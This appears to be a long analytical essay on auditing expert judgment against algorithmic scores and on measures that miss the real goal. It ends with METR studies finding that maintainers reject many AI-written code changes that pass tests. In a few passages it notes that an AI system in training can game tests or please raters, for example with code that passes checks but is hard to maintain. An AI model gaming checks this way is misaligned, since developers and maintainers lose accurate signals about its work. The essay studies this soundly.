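If physicians know nothing relevant beyond the score's nine inputs, swapping their decisions for two patients with identical inputs, one hospitalized and one sent home, should not change the number of errors on average. If only the hospitalized patient comes to harm, both decisions were right and a swap would make both wrong. If only the patient sent home comes to harm, a swap would correct both. If both or neither come to harm, the number of errors stays the same.

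Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Swapping the decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. To check whether this could be luck, they gave each pair a 50% chance of being swapped, counted the errors, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real decisions had fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones (p < 0.001). With all 1,808 possible pairs, 265 of which did not match exactly, swapping would have added errors in 66 pairs and removed them in four.

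The test needs many patients because most pairs provide no evidence. With only 100 pairs, the counts were five and one, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 6% of the time.

The physicians mainly knew who could safely go home. The figures in the table imply that only about 3% of the patients they sent home came to harm, compared with nearly half of those they admitted. Some of this knowledge may have come from the chart. The score sorts haemoglobin and urea into bands and pulse into two categories, so patients with the same inputs can have different underlying readings, which a finer formula could use. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the inputs.

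### Groups that no allowed formula can divide

Exact matching quickly leaves too few patients in each group to compare. Even these nine coarse inputs divided 2,893 patients into 669 groups, averaging about four patients each. A researcher who tested every group at the usual 5% level would expect about 33 false positives even if the physicians had no extra knowledge.

In their 2024 study of the same patients, Alur and colleagues therefore grouped patients who may differ on the chart but whose differences no formula of a chosen kind can exploit. Let X be a patient's recorded data, let Y be 1 if the patient comes to harm and 0 otherwise, and let F be the set of allowed formulas, each of which turns X into a prediction f(X) between 0 and 1. A group S is α-indistinguishable if

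|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α for every f in F

The covariance measures how much predictions and outcomes rise and fall together within the group. If α is small, no allowed formula is much help in predicting which members will come to harm, whether the group's overall risk is high or low.

Let D be 1 if the physician admits the patient and 0 otherwise. Predicting the group's average rate of harm for everyone in it gives a mean squared error of Var(Y), and no allowed formula can improve on that by more than 2α. Letting the prediction depend on D lowers the error by Cov(D, Y)² / Var(D). Because D is either 0 or 1, Var(D) is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(D, Y)². If 4 Cov(D, Y)² is larger than 2α, the prediction that uses the physician's decision has a lower error than every allowed formula.

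Suppose 40 of the 100 patients in a group come to harm, and the physician admits 70 patients, including 38 of those 40. The covariance between admission and harm is 0.38 − 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.10. Predicting a 40% risk for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.24. Predicting 54% for admitted patients and 7% for those sent home reduces it to 0.19.

Alur and colleagues considered all decision trees that ask at most three yes-or-no questions in a row about the nine inputs and the score itself. A learning procedure then sorted the patients into seven groups that these trees could barely divide further. On 724 patients held back for testing, the physicians' decisions still correlated with harm within these groups, most strongly in the fourth. The physicians clearly knew something beyond the inputs and the score, but using their decisions in all seven groups lowered the mean squared error only from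 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

### When to ask the physician

With these groups, a hospital can follow a simple rule of asking the physician only where the physician's decisions predict harm, and treating all patients alike within each of the other groups. For each of the seven groups, the hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the physician, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies.

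One of these policies admits everyone in the highest-risk group, whose members have at least a 90% chance of harm, and leaves everyone else to the physician. It automates 7.6% of decisions without changing the results, because the physicians admitted every patient in that group anyway. Another policy leaves only the fourth group to the physician and automates 86% of decisions. In the test sample, it admits 97.4% of the patients who come to harm and 53.6% of those who don't. The physicians admitted 99.7% and 77.0%, respectively.

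If 42% of the 724 test patients came to harm, the second policy would avoid about 98 needless admissions and send home about seven more patients who came to harm. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use because the guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of such patients. The test can show where a physician's judgment carries information, but the hospital has to decide how many needless admissions it will accept to avoid one missed bleed.

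Judgment can also be informative without being worth following outright. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. In 148 images, all eight algorithms reported a partly or fully collapsed lung. The paper's percentages imply that the algorithms were right on 106 of these and wrong on 42. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106. Letting this radiologist override the algorithms would therefore give 107 correct answers instead of 106.

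The radiologist's opinion is more useful as evidence. Of the 35 patients this radiologist cleared, 49% had a collapsed lung, compared with 72% of all 148 patients. That difference might justify another test before treatment. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they disagreed with the algorithms because they read the same images differently. But the "correct" answers were the majority votes of five other radiologists, so any mistake that radiologists tend to share would count as knowledge.

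### Small groups and outcomes that treatment changes

Using seven groups instead of 669 gives each group enough patients but weakens the conclusion. The physicians added information that decision trees with three questions missed, but a more complex formula might have found it in the chart. Ruling out more complex formulas would require narrower groups, and therefore more patients. Alur and colleagues also could not confirm that their groups fully met the definition, though they could still check directly whether the physicians' decisions predicted harm within each group.

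A harder problem is that the physician's decision can affect the recorded outcome. Suppose 40% of the patients in a group are bleeding badly enough for a specialist to operate, and the physician admits people at random. Of the patients admitted, 40% have the procedure and count as harmed. Of those sent home, only 20% die or return, because half of the bleeds stop without treatment. Admission therefore predicts recorded harm, even though the physician didn't know who was bleeding.

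Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure, and that the researchers could see whether patients sent home returned. This keeps physicians from confirming their own predictions, but it doesn't rule out the effect in the example.

The difficulty is greatest when changing the outcome is the expert's job. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) applied the test to student advisers at Georgia State University, who recorded their advice by choosing from a list of 20 actions. Five kinds of action were related to students' later grades or continued enrolment beyond what the recorded data could explain. But Schechtman and colleagues prove that such data alone can't establish expertise. The relationship may exist because advisers noticed which students needed help, or because the advice affected everyone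 who received it. Good advice can even look harmful if advisers give it mostly to students in trouble. To find out what the advisers had known, Schechtman and colleagues read their notes, which mentioned things like money problems and career goals.

### A fault in a child-welfare risk score

The bleeding score worked as its designers intended, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what experts do when a score is wrong. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval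 to decline it.

A software fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what they had done.

The workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 34%. When the label was wrong, they overrode it more often, in 43% of cases, but still investigated the other 57%. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Below the highest scores, they showed no such clear skill at spotting scores that were too high.

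Like the bleeding test, this comparison tests whether people can separate cases with similar displayed scores. But the workers had heard the call and could look up the correct records, so the results show that they could detect a faulty measurement, not that they knew more than a working tool. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the families investigated despite scores that were too low, but to only 15% of the other families investigated with displayed scores in that range. This suggests that the workers chose well, but nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases the workers declined.

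The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. A more accurate tool could make such corrections rarer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical studies and describes a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting its errors.

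### An audit of AI evaluators, step by step

AI developers could test their evaluators in the same way, using the measured score in place of the Glasgow-Blatchford score, the evaluator's verdict in place of the physician's decision, and a slower but better criterion in place of harm.

1. Collect pairs of outputs that answer the same prompt and have the same measured score, such as two programs that pass all the tests. If the prompts differ, an evaluator can do well merely by rejecting answers to hard prompts. Match the outputs on length too, if possible, because a simple formula could use it.
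2. Choose the later criterion before anyone judges the outputs. It should be closer to the real goal than the measured score, and it should not be another opinion of the same kind.
3. Ask for verdicts without showing evaluators the scores, the outputs' authors or one another's verdicts. Ask for some verdicts again several weeks later to measure noise.
4. Observe the later criterion for all the outputs, or for a random sample, whatever the evaluators thought of them. Nobody should repair an output in the meantime because an evaluator criticised it.
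5. Find the pairs in which both the verdicts and the later results differ. Count how often the evaluator favoured the better output, and compare this with coin tosses.
6. Check on new outputs how much the verdicts improve predictions of the criterion. Give them weight in the reward only for the kinds of output where they help.

Suppose 10% of programs that pass their tests later fail, and an evaluator rejects 40% of those and 15% of the rest. If failures are independent, exactly one program fails in about 90 of 500 pairs. In about 39 of these 90, the evaluator rejects only one program, which is the one that fails in about 31 pairs and the sound one in about eight. This would be strong evidence that the evaluator detects something the tests miss, even though it accepts most of the programs that later fail.

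Knowing who wrote an output can distort people's judgment of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked programmers how willing they would be to accept a code change without further explanation after it had passed its automatic checks. For all eight kinds of change in the survey, they were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones. For changes that reorganise code, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher.

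*The learner who does not learn* (2026) shows how to collect blind judgments. Thirty-one educators rated an AI tutor's plans in two rounds several weeks apart. Between rounds, the researchers replaced some plans with a retrained model's output and left the others unchanged, without telling the educators which were which. Any change in the ratings of the unchanged plans must come from the raters.

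The later criterion, whether code needs a repair soon after release, also needs checking. Such repairs are a sign of bad code, but they are rare. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that only 4.5% of the accepted code changes by AI agents had a verified fix within 30 days. Repairs can also reflect how busy a programmer is. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), programmers who submitted AI-labelled changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. An audit should therefore test whether the verdicts also predict an outcome that code quality would not affect.

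Developers would have to repeat the audit as training proceeds. Evaluators who can pick the better of two ordinary answers may fail once training has shaped the answers to please them.

### Published tests of evaluators

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this full test for human evaluators of AI outputs. The closest study uses AI reviewers. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's tests, and the reviewers could not see the official solution or the stricter tests later used to check the code. After those tests and a recheck of the labels, 55 changes counted as wrong and 35 as correct.

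Across all models and effort settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of wrong changes and 9% of correct ones. All the changes had the same measured score, so the verdicts added information that the score lacked. But Shen and colleagues deliberately included many wrong changes, whereas only about 17% of all test-passing Django changes fail the stricter tests. At that rate, only about half of the reviewers' rejections would be right, and acting on them would lower the share of accepted changes that are wrong from 17% to about 11%. The stricter tests are also a doubtful criterion for correctness, because for 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the original request may not have required what the failing test checks.

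Qi, Li and colleagues (*Merged, Not Measured*, 2026) reran AI-written changes that were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 changes that maintainers had accepted, 18 delivered the improvement, compared with six of 23 they had rejected. This suggests the maintainers knew something about which changes would work, but Qi and colleagues selected and tested the two sets differently. The maintainers also knew which agent had written each change, and they accepted more from agents with a good record in their project.

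Other research on people who evaluate AI has addressed different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined consistency and found that removing very inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for errors that arise when a rater's condition changes during the work. An evaluator could pass both checks and still add nothing to an automatic score. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) did compare preferences with results, and found that the 243 programmers' preferences matched how helpful they thought an AI assistant was, but not necessarily how well they worked with it.

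Education may be a good place to run the full test. *StudentBench* (2026) collected 2,028 comparisons of AI-written lesson plans from 51 expert tutors and separately measured how much students learned from AI tutors. An audit would take pairs of plans with equal automatic scores, teach similar students from each, and check whether students learned more from the plan the experts preferred.

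## Health costs and school test scores: when the recorded outcome is not the goal

An audit of evaluators is only as good as the later outcome it checks them against. If the recorded outcome differs from the goal, a formula can predict that outcome accurately and still select the wrong people for help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this fault in a commercial risk score that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care (*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, 2019).

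### A health score that predicted costs

The extra care comes from programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use a score to decide who should get one. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3%, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile.

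The study compares 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, where patients were selected automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

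The score did not use race, and it predicted its target, each patient's medical costs over the coming year, well. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a doctor, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Sick people who receive little care have low medical costs, so a hospital that checked the score only against costs would have found nothing wrong.

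### A new target and the doctors' corrections

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new scores in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest values on each score.

| Outcome the score predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
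| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three scores identify expensive and ill patients reasonably well, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million people, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index of predicted health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

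Doctors corrected much less of the gap. They saw information from patients' records and insurance claims before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the people who entered the programme were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the programme had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions.

The doctors do not seem to have found the sickest patients either. The patients enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample. Choosing patients at random would have given 3.4%, and choosing them by predicted illness 6.4%. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors, such as which practice a patient used, so these figures do not measure the doctors' judgment alone. Still, giving doctors the final say did little to make up for a badly chosen target.

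A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, the score is meant to find the patients who would benefit most from the extra care, and hospitals only assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. The count also includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so it may understate the needs of people who rarely see one.

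### Four ways to weight good teaching

The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, studied about 3,000 volunteer teachers in American city school districts. It measured their work in three ways. The first was value-added, the amount by which pupils' state test results exceed what their earlier scores and backgrounds would predict. Trained observers also rated videos of lessons, and pupils answered a survey about things like how clearly the teacher explained the material. The project averaged the observers' ratings of eight components of teaching, so these scores were more structured than a typical holistic judgment.

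Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, checked these measures by randomly assigning classes to teachers. Pupils learned more from teachers who had scored highly on the previous year's measures, and by about the predicted amount. Rothstein and Mathis (2013), in *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project*, point out that many pupils did not stay with their assigned teacher, and that in some districts only about a quarter did. Rothstein and Mathis consider the results good evidence that value-added is unbiased for typical maths teachers, but inconclusive for English.

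The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) compares four weightings of the three measures. The first uses the weights that best predict a teacher's effect on state tests, which gives value-added 65% to 91%. The second gives value-added 50% and the other two measures 25% each. The third weights all three equally, and the fourth gives observation 50% and the others 25% each.

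The project also gave pupils harder tests, which did not count towards any of the weightings. The maths test had four or five open-ended problems, and pupils had to explain their answers in the reading test. In the table, reliability is how consistent a teacher's combined score is from year to year. The other figures are correlations between that score and the teacher's lasting effect on each kind of test.

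| Pupils and criterion | Best for state tests | 50% state tests | Equal weights | 50% observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary English: reliability | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Elementary English: state tests | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Elementary English: harder tests | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Elementary maths: reliability | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Elementary maths: state tests | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
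| Elementary maths: harder tests | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Middle-school English: reliability | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Middle-school English: state tests | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Middle-school English: harder tests | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Middle-school maths: reliability | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Middle-school maths: state tests | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Middle-school maths: harder tests | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

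Moving weight from state tests to observers and pupils always makes the score worse at predicting state tests. It makes the score somewhat better at predicting the harder tests in middle schools, but worse at predicting them in elementary maths. Many of these differences are small, and some may be due to chance, because the project calculated them from correlations between measures, and those correlations have standard errors of around 0.1.

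Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching*, calculated that even the best possible weights would predict the harder tests poorly, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.45. These tests evidently reflect a part of teaching that value-added scores, observers' ratings and pupils' ratings largely fail to capture.

The MET project warned against relying on observers alone, whose ratings correlated just 0.14 with state tests in middle-school English. Their ratings correlated 0.25 with the harder tests, and Mihaly and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of only about 0.27 for value-added alone. The observers therefore predicted the measured outcome poorly, but they were almost as good as value-added at predicting something closer to the goal. In elementary maths, however, the figures imply about 0.07 for observers and 0.30 for value-added.

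Mihaly and colleagues estimate that classroom observations were less reliable than value-added scores, which are based on tests, in maths but more reliable in English. Assuming two observers who each rated two lessons, they estimate a reliability between 0.40 and 0.68 for a year's observations, compared with 0.32 to 0.85 for value-added.

### Choosing what counts as good teaching

Mihaly and colleagues also found that each measure, such as value-added or observation, was the best predictor of its own later results, and that the other measures added little. Rothstein and Mathis conclude that these correlations shouldn't change anyone's mind, because people can find equally good reason in them to give test scores nearly all the weight or to rely on observation, depending on which they already trust. As with Recht's parole boards, somebody has to choose the outcome before statistics can be used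 to set the weights.

The MET project partly made that choice by requiring every measure to predict pupils' test results. It left out a test of whether teachers understood how pupils learn their subject, because teachers who scored higher on it were not substantively better at raising achievement. Yet those teachers seemed to get somewhat higher ratings from observers who used subject-specific criteria. A rule that accepts only judgments that predict test scores will reject judgments that are valuable for what the tests omit. A rejected judgment may still be unsound, but its failure to predict test scores is not enough to show that.

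When people disagree about the target, Mihaly and colleagues see an advantage in weighting the measures roughly equally. The resulting score is never the best predictor of any single measure, but it is fairly close to the best for several. Rothstein and Mathis reply that the right compromise depends on how schools use the score, since some uses require accuracy and others require stability from year to year.

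### A goal with an omitted part

A simple model covers both the hospital and the schools. Let the goal be q + t, where q is the part that the measure records exactly and t is the part it omits. In a school, q could be the skills on the state test and t everything else that pupils should learn. A judge's rating J equals q + t plus noise. Suppose that t averages zero, is unrelated to q and has a variance of 1, and that the noise has a variance of 4.

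Subtracting the measure from the rating leaves J − q, which is t plus noise. Only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 of its variance comes from t, so the best estimate of t is 0.2(J − q). Adding q gives the best estimate of the goal:

q + 0.2(J − q) = 0.8q + 0.2J

The weights and the error variance of 0.8 are the same as for two signals of one goal with typical errors of 1 and 2, because omitting t hurts accuracy as much as a random error with a variance of 1.

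Here, though, the remedy is to add judges. Longer tests and larger samples don't help, because the measure already records q perfectly. Averaging four independent judges reduces the noise variance to 1 and raises the best weight on judgment to 0.5. With 16 judges, the best weight rises to 0.8. Scoring every prediction against q would give the judges a weight of zero.

In the hospital, t is the need for care that spending does not reflect, and its average is higher for Black patients than for White patients. If the difference is one point, a doctor whose ratings are unbiased but noisy, and therefore get a weight of 0.2, restores only 0.2 points of it on average. Predicting illness directly can restore much more, because the new measure records part of t. When a measure misses the same thing for a whole group of people, replacing it is better than asking a judge to correct it one case at a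 time.

### When people shift effort to what counts

These weights assume that nobody changes q or t in response to them. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers employees who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Strong rewards for a measured task draw effort away from the others. One of the paper's examples is proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and concentrate on tested skills.

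Suppose a teacher has 26 hours a week to divide between q and t, and that x hours on either one produce √x units of it. The teacher's reward puts a weight of w on the judge's rating and 1 − w on the measure. On average, the reward is

(1 − w)q + w(q + t) = q + wt

The teacher earns the most by spending w² hours on t for every hour on q. At that ratio, another minute on either adds the same amount to the reward.

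| Weight on judgment | Hours on q | Hours on t | Total achieved, q + t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 7.2 |

Giving the judge's rating a weight of 0.2 is best for estimating the goal but far too low for steering effort. It rewards q five times as much as t, because the measure and the rating both include q but only the rating includes t. Choosing weights by their accuracy on past data will give judgment too little weight whenever the people being scored can shift their effort.

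In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), the economist George Baker treats such distortion as the angle between two arrows. One arrow shows how much each kind of effort adds to the goal, and the other shows how much it adds to the reward. In this example the arrows are (1, 1) and (1, w), and the total achieved is 7.2 times the cosine of the angle. With no weight on judgment (w = 0), the angle is 45 degrees, the cosine is 0.71 and the total is 5.1. A measure can correlate well with the goal in past data even when the angle is wide.

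Putting all the weight on judgment also makes the teacher's pay riskier. The judge's noise then gives the reward a variance of 4, compared with 0.16 at a weight of 0.2, and most people want compensation for pay that depends so much on luck. A fixed salary gives the teacher no extra reason to work harder, but it avoids both problems if the teacher would work the 26 hours anyway and cares equally about q and t. Holmstrom and Milgrom can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good objective measures and employees who respond strongly to incentives.

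An AI system in training can shift effort in the same way, for example by producing code that passes the tests but is hard to maintain. It does not need compensation for rewards that depend partly on luck, though a noisier reward makes training less efficient. There is therefore one less reason to give human judgment little weight, as long as the system cannot raise its ratings without doing better work.

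The MET data cannot show how much teachers would shift their effort, because nobody's job or pay depended on the project's scores. Rothstein and Mathis list several ways to raise value-added without teaching better, such as arranging to get different pupils, taking time from untested subjects and coaching test technique. They also report that American teachers who could earn bonuses had no higher value-added than those who could not. So stronger incentives do not always shift effort, even towards the measured outcome.

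### Pay that depends on a promise

Many employers add a manager's assessment to counter such distortions. At 17 American investment banks, bonuses in sales and trading depended largely on subjective appraisals, although a trader's profits are easy to measure. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) analyses how employers can combine subjective appraisals with objective measures. A firm can write a bonus for measured sales into a contract, but a court cannot check whether an employee deserved a bonus for good judgment, so the employee has to trust the firm to pay it.

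The firm will keep its word if the future value of the employee's trust exceeds the bonus. Suppose the bonus is $10,000 and trust earns the firm an extra $2,000 a year. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth $20,000 today, so the firm pays. Now suppose a better sales measure makes the contract without trust almost as profitable, so that trust adds only $800 a year. That income is worth $8,000 today, so the firm does better by breaking its promise. A good measure can therefore make fair use of judgment impossible, even where judgment would have produced the better result.

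Better measures can also have the opposite effect. Baker and colleagues show that they can make the whole relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by cheating and can put more weight on subjective assessment. In some cases, neither objective nor subjective incentives are profitable alone, but a combination is.

### Lenient ratings and favourites

In practice, supervisors often give nearly everyone a good rating. *The Widget Effect* (Weisberg, Sexton and colleagues, 2009) found that American school districts with only two possible ratings judged more than 99% of teachers satisfactory. In districts with more levels, 94% of teachers received one of the top two. These ratings barely distinguish one teacher from another, so they can do little to correct a measure's errors.

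Compressing the ratings does more damage than leniency that raises them all equally. If a supervisor's rating rises by only a quarter of a point for each point of real quality, equal weights on the rating and the measure again reward q five times as much as t. Multiplying the ratings by four restores the balance but also quadruples any noise in them.

The MET project found a more favourable pattern in Hillsborough County, Florida, where 53 school administrators and 76 peer observers rated videos of 67 teachers. Administrators rated teachers from their own schools somewhat higher than outsiders did, but ranked them very similarly. Administrators also saw larger differences between teachers, which made their ratings more reliable. But no teacher's pay depended on these ratings, so the administrators had less reason to be lenient than in a real evaluation.

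Favouritism is harder to remove because a supervisor may favour the same people every time. In *Favoritism in Organizations* (1996), the economists Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel argue that firms may respond by limiting supervisors' authority and relying more on bureaucratic rules. Some of the bias is by race or gender, which Obermeyer and colleagues mention as a problem for hiring algorithms that learn to predict supervisors' ratings.

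Employees can also spend time flattering the supervisor. Suppose that in the 26-hour example, time spent on flattery raises the rating as much as time spent on t. If judgment gets all the weight, the teacher spends a third of the week on flattery, and q + t falls from 7.2 to 5.9. A weight of 0.5 gives 6.2, the highest total possible at any weight. An imperfect measure is therefore worth keeping in the reward when employees can flatter the supervisor, because flattery does not affect the measure.

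Independent ratings can show whether a supervisor has favourites. The MET project recommends adding observers from outside the school, perhaps for only a sample of teachers. It also found that adding a second observer improved reliability significantly more than having the same observer watch a second lesson.

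## Coding agents: passing tests compared with acceptance by maintainers

Software projects allow a more direct comparison than schools, because tests and a maintainer can assess the same code. Much of that code now comes from coding agents, AI systems that read and edit a project's files on their own. The maintainer's verdict is also close to the real goal, since the maintainer decides whether the project accepts the code and then has to maintain it.

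### Fifteen changes and no merges

The emoji function that passed all 26 tests came from a METR study of 18 tasks in two large open-source projects. The agent ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The projects' own programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent passed the projects' tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. Researchers reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none ready to merge into the project's main code without further work.

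| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of the five faults. Changes that passed the tests usually had a working core function, but they had the other faults about as often as changes that failed. In the terms of the school example, documentation and formatting belong to t, the part of the goal that the measure omits, and the test results barely predicted it.

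Four passing changes is a very small sample, though. Even if half of all test-passing changes were fit to merge, a sample of four would include none of them one time in 16. Some of the rejected changes also needed little work. METR very roughly estimates that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original had taken. Both projects are also mature, with hundreds of contributors, so they require more documentation and testing than most software does.

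### Blind review by maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study with a stronger design. Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects.

The researchers mixed in human-written changes and did not tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each change or requested corrections. For each rejection, they gave a main reason and estimated how close the change was to being acceptable. They were told to ignore missing tests, which made the new review more lenient in that respect than the earlier study. Missing tests were the one fault that all four test-passing changes in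 the earlier study shared.

On average across the five models, the share of changes that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge. Correcting for the maintainers' own inconsistency reduced the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that about 58% of changes passed the tests, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

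The corrected gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had only one reviewer each, so a strict reviewer could explain part of the difference. Even when the researchers counted a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the corrected scores were only about half the test scores.

Some rejected changes had not solved the problem or had broken other code, which better tests might have caught. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of problems differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 did considerably better on the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of changes that maintainers accepted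 barely rose, because many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed on code quality instead.

The difference is larger still when converted into task length. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The evidence that this gap is growing is much weaker. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best of their time.

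### What the 68% baseline corrects

METR bases the correction on 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 32 of these, or 68%, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score is 50%, meaning that they accept its changes half as often as the human-written ones.

Suppose a share g of the changes under review are truly fit to merge. Maintainers accept a fit change with probability a and an unfit one with probability b, so the share they accept is

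ag + b(1 − g)

If all the human-written changes were fit, a is 0.68. If maintainers also never accept an unfit change, b is zero, and dividing by 0.68 gives exactly g. The correction therefore removes the effect of wrongful rejections, whether they come from a bad day or from general severity, as long as they affect human and AI work equally.

The correction does not account for unfit changes that maintainers accept, which inflates the agents' scores. If maintainers accept 10% of unfit changes, an acceptance rate of 34% gives a corrected score of 50%, but only 41% of the changes were fit.

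A bias against AI code would have the opposite effect. The review was blind, but AI-written code often has recognizable patterns, and maintainers may remember human-written changes their project merged. Suppose they accept 68% of fit human changes but only 58% of fit AI changes, and never accept unfit ones. If half of a model's changes were fit, its raw rate would be 29% and its corrected score 43%, and reviewing more changes would not reveal the bias.

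The 68% also comes from a small sample of 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to a corrected score between 42% and 62%. The study's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

The baseline also doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, or why. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the changes between them, so the 32% rejection rate could reflect inconsistency, stable differences between reviewers, or standards that have risen since the projects merged the code. The researchers did check for one source of noise, and found that maintainers became neither stricter nor more lenient as they saw more solutions to the same problem.

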